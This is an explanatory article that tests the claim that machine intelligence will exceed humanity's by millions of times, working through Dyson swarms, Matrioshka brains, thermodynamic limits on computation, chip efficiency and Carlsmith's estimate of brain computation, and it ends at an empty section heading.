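# Energy, computation and the claim that machine intelligence will dwarf biological intelligence

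## The claim and the quantities behind it

Some technologists and futurists hold that machine intelligence will exceed all biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. They argue that intelligence grows with computation, that computation grows with the energy available, and that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than everything alive on Earth uses. Almost all of that sunlight misses the planets. They conclude that a civilisation that used even a small part of it to run computers would have far more intelligence in its machines than in its people.

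Versions of the idea go back at least to the 1990s, when they appeared mostly in futurist essays and speculation about extraterrestrial life. The idea has since become part of a business case. In June 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, wrote that a millionth of the Sun's power would give AI "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". Business Today's *Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power* (2026) reproduces the post.

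### Four steps and one formula

The argument has four steps:

1. Someone captures a certain amount of power, from a power station or from sunlight.
2. Computers use that power to perform a certain number of operations each second.
3. That many operations each second match the computing speed of a certain number of human brains.
4. That number of brains amounts to a certain quantity of intelligence.

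The first three fit into one line:

**brain equivalents = watts × operations per joule ÷ operations per second per brain**

A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second. Energy statistics are usually yearly totals, in exajoules (10^18 joules) or terawatt-hours (10^12 watts for one hour). Dividing them by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives watts, so one exajoule a year is about 3.2 × 10^10 W. In the formula, "watts" means the electricity that reaches the processors, which is much less than the sunlight that falls on a solar panel.

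Operations per joule measures the machine's efficiency. AI hardware mainly performs floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. Engineers give its speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. This figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. A chip built for both 16-bit and 4-bit operations performs roughly four times as many 4-bit operations per second, but four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision on 700 watts, or about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule.

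The Landauer limit is the minimum energy a machine must give off as heat when it erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). At room temperature the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. A single floating-point operation on an ordinary chip involves many erasures.

The last term is the hardest to estimate. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so nobody can directly measure a brain's speed in FLOP/s. A widely used 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

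Suppose, for example, that a data centre delivers one gigawatt (10^9 W) to its processors, that they perform 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, and that matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying watts by operations per joule gives 10^21 operations per second, and dividing that by 10^15 gives a million brain equivalents. The low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain would instead give a hundred million, and the high end ten thousand. A tenfold error in any term changes the answer by a factor of ten.

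A brain equivalent measures only computing speed. The data centre would have its million brain equivalents even if its computations were useless, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone has software that can do with 10^15 FLOP/s what a person does with a brain.

The first three steps only multiply and divide counts of joules and operations, which instruments can measure, though the figure for the brain may be uncertain. The fourth step, from a million brain equivalents to "a million times the intelligence", is different because no instrument measures intelligence in this way. It assumes that intelligence rises in proportion to computation, and also that one intelligence can be a million times as great as another. Such comparisons require what measurement theorists call a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length does. IQ scores are not on a ratio scale. They show where a person stands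 relative to other people, so somebody with a score of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of somebody with 70.

### Dyson swarms and the Kardashev scale

The larger versions of the claim need more power than a planet can supply, so their proponents borrow two ideas from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a species expanding into space might eventually surround its star with an "artificial biosphere" that lived on all of the star's light. Dyson partly had new infrared detectors in mind, as Wright (2023) recounts in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. Because energy is conserved, the species would have to give off as much energy as it took in, most of it as waste heat, and astronomers could look for the glow. Dyson later widened the proposal to include uses other than a habitat, without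 guessing at motives, and Wright's analysis includes computation among those uses.

Four years after Dyson's paper, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev gave the structure its usual name, the Dyson sphere, and ranked civilisations by the power they use. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) summarises the Kardashev scale as three levels: a Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II the whole output of its star, and a Type III the output of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later added values between these levels with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10, where P is power in watts, so each whole step is a factor of ten billion. Humanity is at about 0.73. Wright estimates that people have put roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, which block about 10^-19 of the sunlight that would otherwise escape,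 and rates them at only 0.14 on the same scale.

The practical design for capturing much or all of a star's light is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate satellites on their own orbits. Nachtrieb and Smith picture the satellites beaming power to planets and stations by laser or microwave. A satellite that carried its own computers could use the power on the spot and send back only data. A solid shell around the Sun is not a serious alternative. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would take about an Earth's mass of material, and Nachtrieb and Smith add that a rigid shell would be mechanically impossible and unstable.

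Kardashev calculated that energy use growing at 1% a year would reach Type II in 3,200 years. Nachtrieb (of MIT's Sloan School) and Smith (of the rocket company Blue Origin) redo the calculation with t = ln(L ÷ D) ÷ r, where L is the Sun's output, D is present demand and r is the growth rate. With today's demand, the logarithm is 30.6. At 2.14% a year, the average growth in energy use since 1964, demand would match all the sunlight that strikes the Earth in about 420 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,430. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could push growth in electricity demand to 15% a year, and at that rate demand would match the Sun's output in about 200 years.

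Because of the logarithm, the Sun's brightness hardly affects these dates. A star ten times as bright would delay them by only 110 years at the historical rate. The dates depend much more on r, which is an input to the calculation, and nothing in the expression implies that r will stay constant for centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith also point out a limit on energy use on Earth. Energy from fuels or fusion ends as heat that the Earth has to radiate away on top of the heat from the Sun, and enough of it would bring the surface to the boiling point of water.

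### The reference quantities

The Sun's total power output, the solar luminosity, is 12 × 10^15 exajoules a year in Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. The Earth intercepts 4.53 × 10^-10 of it, or a little under half a billionth. This fraction is the area of the planet's disc, πR², divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit, 4πd².

Nachtrieb and Smith put humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year. That is the 2024 supply of coal, oil, natural gas, nuclear power and modern renewables (178 + 193 + 148 + 31 + 83) in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). It excludes the firewood and similar fuels that households burn in the traditional way, which bring the agency's total to 654 exajoules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) covers only commercially traded energy and gives 600 exajoules for 2025. All three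 figures are within 10% of 2 × 10^13 W, so any of them can be used in arguments about factors of a million.

That total includes electricity. The Energy Institute puts world generation in 2025 at 32,202 terawatt-hours. This is roughly consistent with the IEA's figures of 31,229 terawatt-hours generated in 2024 and demand growth of about 800 terawatt-hours in 2025 (*Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*). The Energy Institute estimates that data centres used 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, with AI accounting for only part of that use.

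A human brain uses about 20 W, the usual textbook figure. This is roughly a fifth of the 100 W or so that a resting adult uses. Multiplying 20 W by the IEA's 2024 population figure of 8.09 billion gives the total power of all living human brains.

| Quantity | Power in watts | Multiple of all living brains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar luminosity | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^15 | Nachtrieb and Smith |
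| Sunlight striking the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.1 million | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| Humanity's energy use | 2.0 × 10^13 | 125 | Nachtrieb and Smith, from IEA data |
| World electricity generation | 3.7 × 10^12 | 23 | Energy Institute |
| All living human brains | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1 | 20 W × IEA population |
| Data centres | 9.0 × 10^10 | 0.56 | Energy Institute |
| One human brain | 20 | 1.2 × 10^-10 | Textbook value |

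The multiples compare only power. Data centres already draw more than half as much power as all living human brains, but this doesn't measure how much thinking goes on in either. The multiples would carry over to brain equivalents unchanged only if a computer performed as many operations per joule as a brain does and received all the power in the row. A computer a thousand times less efficient would divide every multiple by a thousand, and a more efficient one would raise them in proportion.

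### Three meanings of "exceeds human intelligence"

"Exceeds" is as vague as "intelligence". People who say that AI will exceed human intelligence may mean any of three things, and one of them could be true even if the others are false.

They may mean that one system beats any one person. A contest can settle this, at least for a given task. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a single machine that could do nothing but play chess, won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Musk was talking about individual ability when he said that AI already converses better than the great majority of people. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) carries an edited Chinese translation of the interview, which is dated 1 December 2026.

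Or they may mean that machines together do more cognitive work than people together. This is a claim about aggregate capacity, and it leaves open how hard a problem any one machine can solve. Enough machines with the ability of a competent clerk could surpass humanity in this sense even if none of them was better than the best clerk. Musk's forecast in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years is most naturally read this way. So is his prediction in the December interview that the total of digital intelligence will be millions of times the biological total, or more.

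The third and most demanding meaning is that machines can do things that no group of people could do, however large the group and however long it worked. Larger groups are not always more capable. In 1999, Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Musk also moved to this meaning in the December interview, when he said that wars and alliances between nations would look to a superintelligence much as the quarrels of chimpanzee troops look to a human observer, a difference that more chimpanzees would not close.

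A count of brain equivalents is most relevant to aggregate capacity, since both are totals, but it leaves out the software. Anyone who concludes from the count that one machine will outdo every person assumes that somebody can build a single system that uses the computation well. The conclusion that machines will do what no group of people could requires a further assumption that enough ordinary work, added together or sped up, becomes work of a different kind.

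## Bradbury's Matrioshka brain and the computation a star could power

In the late 1990s Robert Bradbury, an American programmer and entrepreneur, proposed a machine that would use a star's entire energy output for computation. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls, because it consists of several Dyson swarms, each enclosing the last. The idea spread through notes on his website and messages to a mailing list. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, described his main paper as "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. Astronomers still cite the design when they ask how much computing a star could support.

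### From the innermost layer to the outermost

The innermost swarm orbits close to the star. Its satellites absorb sunlight, run computers on it, and radiate the same amount of energy outward as heat. A second swarm, further out and cooler, absorbs that heat, computes with it and radiates in its turn, and so on to a last swarm barely warmer than the space around it. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message of July 1999, Bradbury reckoned that a single swarm might use about 30% of the Sun's energy and that nested swarms could use 80 or 90%. (A J-brain, or Jupiter brain, is the rival design, a single computer the size of a planet.)

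Bradbury placed each layer as close to the star as its material could survive, because a smaller machine has shorter delays between its parts. The material therefore changes from layer to layer. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, from December 1999, lists titanium carbide, which melts above 3,000 °C, and aluminium oxide first, then diamond, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, ordinary silicon, and finally organic molecules and superconductors. Bradbury considered this variety an advantage because builders could use many of the solar system's elements instead of exhausting one. Messages would mostly travel inward, where the paths are shorter, and heat would travel outward to power the slower layers.

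The cold layers have to be enormous. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so at half the temperature it needs sixteen times the area to radiate the same heat. Bradbury accepted that each layer would need more radiator material than the one inside it. He also agreed with a correspondent that enlarging the brain brings diminishing returns, because light takes longer to cross it.

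Bradbury estimated that a Matrioshka brain would have 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion times the "thought capacity" of the human population. The Sun gives off about 2,400 trillion times the power of all living human brains, so his range is roughly what you would get if the machine did as much thinking per joule as a human brain.

### Memory, delay and heat

The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, who had read Bradbury's collection of papers, worked through the physics of such machines the same year in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999). He considered how densely a computer can store information, how fast its parts can communicate and how it can get rid of heat. He left software aside, though he thought it might be the harder barrier.

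Memory can be very compact. DNA stores one bit in about 32 atoms, and Sandberg cites a design for molecular memory that needs about ten. A cubic centimetre of this molecular memory would hold 5 × 10^21 bits.

Signal delay is a worse problem. Sandberg measures it by the number of processing cycles that pass while a signal crosses the machine. In a human brain, signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second and neurons need about a millisecond per cycle, so the number is about one. In a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, signals between distant parts take 660 seconds on average. Processors that switched once every picosecond (10^-12 seconds) would go through more than 600 trillion cycles in that time. A mind that had to act as a unit at human speed could be only about 30,000 kilometres across. Sandberg conjectures that larger minds could work if fast local modules did most of the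 thinking and slow higher levels steered them, somewhat as conscious thought steers reflexes. Without such an arrangement, a star-sized computer would be more like a huge population of separate minds than a single very capable one. Its total capacity would be vast, but it might not be able to solve problems much harder than one of its parts could.

Heat limits how compact a computer can be. At room temperature, a block that stored 10^12 bits in each cubic centimetre and erased every one of them 10^15 times a second would give off at least 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise. A larger block is harder to cool, because the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that sheds it. A swarm of separate satellites has far more surface, but its parts are further apart.

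Two of Sandberg's examples show how much this matters. "Zeus" is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, with a layer of processors 1,350 metres thick over an interior filled with connections. Sandberg keeps it at 4 K, just above the temperature of space, where it can radiate only 10^10 W, enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second. "Uranos" is a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It runs at 395 K and performs 7.9 × 10^45 erasures a second, about thirty trillion times as many. The Uranos figure assumes that 3 × 10^25 W reaches the computers. Sandberg describes this as 30% of the Sun's output, but it is nearer 8%, and 30% would allow about 3 × 10^46 erasures a second.

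### The Landauer ceiling

The number of erasures in Sandberg's swarm depends on how well its satellites convert sunlight. Dividing the star's power by the minimum energy an erasure requires, kT ln 2, gives an upper limit on erasures per second that holds for any technology. For a given star, this limit depends only on the temperature, T.

A shell's distance from its star determines its temperature. The shell has to radiate all the power it receives, which gives T = T\* × √(R\* ÷ R), where T\* and R\* are the temperature and radius of the star's surface and R is the radius of the shell. The Sun's surface is at 5,772 K and the Earth is 215 solar radii away, so a complete shell at the Earth's distance would be at 394 K, or about 120 °C. It would be hotter than a planet in the same orbit because a planet radiates from its whole surface but catches sunlight only on the area of its disc.

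At 394 K, erasing a bit takes at least 3.8 × 10^-21 joules, so the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 W could power at most 10^47 erasures a second.

The astronomer Jason Wright derived a more careful version. In his 2023 analysis, Wright gives the maximum rate of computation as

**r = (4/3) × (L ÷ kT ln 2) × (1 − T ÷ T\*)**

Here r is the number of bit erasures per second, L is the star's luminosity, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature of the shell's outer surface and T\* is that of the star. The middle term is the division above, and the other two come from counting entropy, a measure of disorder, instead of energy. Erasing a bit creates at least k ln 2 of entropy, and a machine that runs for a long time can't store it all, so it has to send it away. Therefore r is the entropy that leaves the shell each second, minus the entropy that arrives with the starlight, divided by k ln 2.

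If the heat passed into a large body at temperature T, a power L would carry away entropy at a rate of L ÷ T. Thermal radiation carries a third more, (4/3) × L ÷ T, because light has pressure as well as energy. Wright explains the extra third by supposing that someone switches the machine on gradually. The first trickle of power leaves from a very cold radiator, where erasing a bit takes almost no energy. Each further trickle warms the radiator slightly, so the next erasure takes more energy. By the time the radiator reaches T, the machine has erased 4/3 as many bits as it would have if every erasure had taken the energy required at T. The factor is consistent with the Landauer limit, which applies to each small step at the temperature of that step. It is easy to miss, and Wright's 2020 review of Dyson spheres left it out, as he later pointed out.

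The starlight also brings in entropy, at a rate of (4/3) × L ÷ T\*. Subtracting it produces the last term, 1 − T ÷ T\*. This is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine running between those two temperatures can turn into work. For the shell at the Earth's distance it is 0.93. Multiplying 10^47 by 4/3 and by 0.93 gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second, a quarter more than the simple division gives.

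In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) reached nearly the same number, about 10^47 bit operations a second, with different assumptions. They took a shell at 290 K that converts 90% of the Sun's power, and they left out the 4/3. Their colder shell raises the result about as much as omitting that factor lowers it. They associate the 290 K shell with the Earth's distance from the Sun, but their own temperature formula puts it at about 1.85 times that distance.

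Scharf and Witkowski then convert bit operations into floating-point operations. They suppose that one operation on 32-bit numbers takes about 32 × 32, or roughly a thousand, bit operations, which gives a ceiling of 10^44 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. This conversion is much less certain than the physics before it, because the number of bit operations depends on the circuit's design and on how many of its steps erase information. By the same rule, an operation on 4-bit numbers would take only 4 × 4, or 16, bit operations, so using 4-bit precision would raise the ceiling 64-fold to nearly 10^46 FLOP/s.

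### A shell as cold as space

A larger figure, about 1.5 × 10^49 bit operations a second, circulates online. It comes from dividing the Sun's output by kT ln 2 with T set to 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang). The division is correct, but the builders of a shell can't choose its temperature independently of its size, because a colder shell has to be bigger.

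The table applies Wright's formula to single shells around the Sun. One astronomical unit (AU) is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

| Temperature | Radius in AU | Area compared with a 1 AU shell | Ceiling in bit erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.024 | 4.4 × 10^46 |
| 394 K | 1 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| 100 K | 15 | 240 | 5.2 × 10^47 |
| 30 K | 170 | 30,000 | 1.8 × 10^48 |
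| 10 K | 1,500 | 2.4 million | 5.3 × 10^48 |

To radiate the Sun's output at 2.7 K, a shell would need a radius of about a third of a light-year, and a signal would take eight months to cross it. But the background radiation would warm this shell from outside as much as the Sun did from inside, so it would settle at about 3.2 K. A surface at exactly the background temperature absorbs as much radiation from space as it emits, so it cannot shed any heat of its own. The figure of 1.5 × 10^49 is therefore a limit that ever larger shells would approach but never reach.

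Sandberg made a related calculation and found a best temperature of 6 K, twice the background temperature, which he rounded to 3 K. A shell at 6 K would be 629 light-hours (about 26 light-days) from the Sun, which he called "far too large to be practical". He said it could perform 1.2 × 10^50 erasures a second, but his formula gives about 3.5 × 10^48, some 35 times fewer.

### Why nesting adds so little

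Bradbury nested his swarms so that the outer ones could use the waste heat of the inner ones. Wright found that, for computers at the Landauer limit, nesting does not increase the total computation. If one shell is at 394 K and another outside it is at 100 K, the inner shell can perform 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. The outer shell receives the same power, but as heat from a body at 394 K instead of light from one at 5,772 K, and it can perform 4.0 × 10^47. The total is 5.2 × 10^47, the same number the 100 K shell could perform alone.

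The inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T\* and the outer shell's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁, so the inner temperature T₁ cancels when the two rates are added. An inner shell only moves some of the erasures closer to the star, and its builders still have to steer and maintain it. Wright finds that inner shells reduce the total rate if the engines that extract the energy fall short of the Carnot efficiency, as real ones do.

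Bradbury's layers help in one case, which includes present-day computers. These use so much more than the Landauer minimum that the energy they need per operation hardly depends on it. The amount of computation then depends on how much work the builders can extract, and the same energy can do work in one layer after another as it cools. With five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, the work adds up to 3.56 times the Sun's output. This doesn't violate the conservation of energy, because each layer passes on as heat everything it has used. But even infinitely many shells between 1,000 K and 10 K would reach only about 5.4 times the Sun's output. A single shell at the Earth's distance could in principle extract 93% of the Sun's output as work, well above Bradbury's 30%. So nesting would multiply the computation by less than six, and the outermost shell would have 2.4 million times the area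 of the single one.

For a large shell at the Landauer limit, the rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass raises the rate by about 19%.

Builders with little material should instead put it close to the star. A panel at 0.15 AU receives about 42 times as much sunlight as the same panel at the Earth's distance. Each erasure takes more energy at 1,000 K, but the panel can still perform about 15 times as many per second. In theory the best position is within two solar radii of the Sun's centre, but a panel there would be hotter than the melting point of tungsten. In practice, the limit would be the heat the computers could survive. Bradbury used much the same rule for his inner layers.

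As more satellites join the swarm, they start to shade each other. On random orbits, satellites with the same total area as a sphere at their orbital distance would catch only 63% of the light. At some point it becomes better to spread the swarm outward. Wright concludes that once a swarm uses about 10% of the starlight, each further gram adds very little. This helps the argument about machine intelligence, since most of the benefit comes long before the swarm is complete. It also means that many more powers of ten beyond 10^47 would have to come from something other than larger structures.

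### Reversible computing and a colder universe

Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, so it does not apply to a computation that erases nothing. Adding two numbers, for example, normally erases information, because a sum of 7 could have come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5. If the computer also keeps one of the two numbers, subtracting it from the sum recovers the other, so the step is reversible. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, though this takes some extra time and memory.

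In principle, then, a limit on erasures does not limit operations. Sandberg relied on this for Uranos, which he gave 10^51 operations a second but fewer than 10^46 erasures a second, so it could erase only one bit in about every 130,000 operations.

The standard reply is that even a reversible computer must correct its errors, and error correction is irreversible because it turns many faulty states into one correct state and loses the record of which fault occurred. Correcting each bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Wright makes the same point about Dyson spheres, where a reversible computer would still have to dispose of the entropy from its errors, and the rate at which it could do so would limit its computation.

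The energy this takes depends on how often errors happen. Heat can flip a memory element from one state to the other, with a probability proportional to e^(−E ÷ kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between them. For a barrier of 10^-19 joules, typical of a molecular bond, the probability at room temperature is about 3 in 10^11 for each thermal jolt. Doubling the barrier squares that probability. A reversible computer doesn't lose the energy of the barrier, so its designers can make the barriers high. Cosmic rays, faulty components and incoming information about the unpredictable outside world also force the computer to erase bits, and higher barriers don't help with all of these. Sandberg judged the remaining energy needs "relatively modest". Scharf and Witkowski add that reversible machines may have to run slowly. The gain could be several powers of ten, but nobody can therefore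 put a firm number on it.

Another proposal is for a civilisation to wait until the universe is colder before computing. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so each joule could then erase more bits. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković used this idea in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) to explain the apparent absence of aliens. They suggested that advanced civilisations may have stored their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools, which they called aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. The background temperature is now 2.7 K and will level off near 2.7 × 10^-30 K after about a trillion years, so waiting could increase the number of erasures per joule by a factor of up to 10^30.

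Bennett himself, with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, disputed the thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argued that a computer erasing a bit uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, and that one bit of negentropy is enough for one erasure at any temperature. In their example, heat flowing from a warmer body to a colder one can drive a machine that erases bits and pushes the disorder into the colder body, until the two temperatures are equal. The total number of erasures depends on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky.

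The universe today is full of matter out of equilibrium, so a civilisation loses nothing by computing now, as long as it doesn't irretrievably radiate its waste heat into space. Waiting helps only when it controls all the matter it can reach and has let all of it settle to equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues see this as a reason for civilisations to expand early rather than lie dormant.

Their reply also clarifies that Wright's formula applies to a machine that runs steadily and radiates all its entropy away. A civilisation could exceed the formula's rate by moving entropy into cold planets or gas, until these warmed up. The dispute over waiting is about total computation over all time. Claims that machines will have millions of times humanity's intelligence are usually about a rate, so any gain in total computation from waiting a trillion years would not support them.

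### Lloyd's speed limit and Bostrom's totals

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd published a limit on the speed of computation that is often quoted beside these and is much larger. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through each second. One kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², and Lloyd calculated that it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

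Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram is about 4,000 times the ceiling for a shell around the whole Sun. The two figures are compatible because Lloyd's leaves out the power supply and counts changes of state, which need not erase anything. A one-kilogram computer could reach his limit only if all its mass took part in the computation as energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. If one operation in 4,000 went wrong, correcting the errors would take the entire erasing capacity of the shell at the Earth's distance. A computer that runs on sunlight would therefore be limited by power and heat long before it reached Lloyd's limit.

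The philosopher Nick Bostrom used such figures in arguments about the long-term future. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he cited Bradbury and assumed that one star could power 10^42 operations a second. He multiplied this by the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and divided by 10^17 operations a second for a human brain, which gave 10^38 simulated people at a time. Bostrom concluded that humanity forgoes about that many lives for each century it delays settling the supercluster.

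In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised the figure for one star to about 10^47 operations a second, a hundred thousand times as much. He estimated that probes could reach between 6 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^20 stars. Taking 10^20 stars, each shining for 10^18 seconds, gives 10^85 operations in all, which he considered enough for at least 10^58 simulated human lives. The new figure for a star matches the Landauer ceiling for a shell at the Earth's distance, if each operation erases one bit. Machines running at that rate would have no room for inefficiency unless they computed reversibly, which Bostrom mentioned as a way to get even more. A factor of 100,000 either way hardly affects his moral argument, which depends only on the number being very large, but it would matter a lot to someone predicting what an actual swarm could do.

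### How far chips are from the ceiling

Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for one 16-bit floating-point operation at full speed. Such an operation takes about 256 bit operations by Scharf and Witkowski's rule, so its Landauer minimum at room temperature is 7 × 10^-19 joules. The chip therefore uses about a million times the minimum. Scharf and Witkowski likewise put the limit "millions of times lower" than the energy use of an average modern computer.

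Living cells do much better at one of their information-handling tasks, building proteins. Scharf and Witkowski cite estimates that a cell spends about 3.2 × 10^-19 joules to add one amino acid to a protein, about 26 times the theoretical minimum of 1.2 × 10^-20 joules.

Chips waste most of their energy in ways that come with the technology. Nearly all of them use CMOS, the standard method of building circuits from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far that method can go. They looked at three ways in which a chip loses energy:

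- Transistors lose energy when they switch. Reliable switching takes ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum, and a single 4-bit operation needs somewhere between 30 and 3,000 switches. If this were the only loss, the limit would be around 1.9 × 10^16 4-bit operations per joule.
- Wires have to charge up each time they carry a signal. Shrinking a chip makes its transistors cheaper to switch but hardly changes the energy needed per centimetre of wire. Sending one bit across a modern chip already takes about 600 femtojoules (10^-15 joules), four times as much as a 16-bit operation in the same list of costs, and fetching a bit from external memory takes about 5,000.
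- Current leaks through transistors even when they are idle. The leak from each one is tiny, but an H100 has 80 billion.

Combining these, Ho and colleagues estimate a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They aimed only to get the power of ten right. The estimate excludes reversible circuits, which would recover the energy stored in each transistor instead of losing it as heat, but would need a substantial redesign.

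Their estimate also assumes that chips operate between 0 and 100 °C, but a complete shell at the Earth's distance would be at 120 °C. Satellites in a sparse swarm could radiate from both faces and would stay at about 58 °C. If they could deliver 93% of the Sun's output to the best possible CMOS chips, the chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^42 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision. H100s with the same power would perform about 5 × 10^38 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Real solar panels would deliver a fifth to a third of the sunlight, so both figures would be several times lower. Better conventional chips would increase computation by a factor of a few hundred. Almost all of the computation in these estimates comes from the Sun's power, which is several thousand trillion times what the world's data centres used in 2025.

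## Carlsmith's estimate of the computation that equals a human brain

To express computing power in brain equivalents, we divide it by the number of operations per second that would match one human brain. Carlsmith (2020) estimated that number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to predict when AI systems could do what people do. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He concluded that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

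Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to do a brain's work, which may be more than is necessary. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the steel's job, but a better design might need fewer. Likewise, there may be a more efficient way to do a brain's work than the brain's own, in which case a data centre would hold more brain equivalents than his figure implies.

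### From synapses to operations

The brain has about 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons. The method that Carlsmith trusts most, the mechanistic method, estimates how much computation it would take to model this signalling. It starts from three numbers:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
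- A spike arrives at each synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second on average.
- Modelling the effect of one arriving spike takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations.

The first two give 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second, and all three together give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates used rates of 10 or even 100 spikes a second, which would raise the result accordingly. Carlsmith chose a lower rate mainly because spikes take energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

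The low figure of one operation per spike comes from a simple model in which a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this with one addition. One study found about 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, or some 26 distinguishable levels, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 operations to the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

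A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The simplest units, like those in artificial neural networks, need about 100 FLOP/s each if the computer updates them every 10 milliseconds. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron, takes 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, these two models give roughly 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for the synapses. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. He allows up to 100 more operations per spike for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little because most of them are slower or less precise. Because all these figures are rough, he leaves the total at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

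The estimate depends heavily on counting operations only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. A single neuron may also be more complicated than these models assume. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The seven-layer network needed about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and at that rate the whole brain would need 2 × 10^21. Carlsmith gives this result limited weight because a smaller network might do the same job and a brain may not need such exact timing.

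Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger. One of them applies the mechanistic method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so this estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could be a similar mistake if the brain uses many unreliable parts to do what one reliable part could do. But the chip example doesn't rule out an estimate that is too low, since a model of the brain that leaves out something essential would fail however fast it ran.

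### The eye, the heat and the wiring

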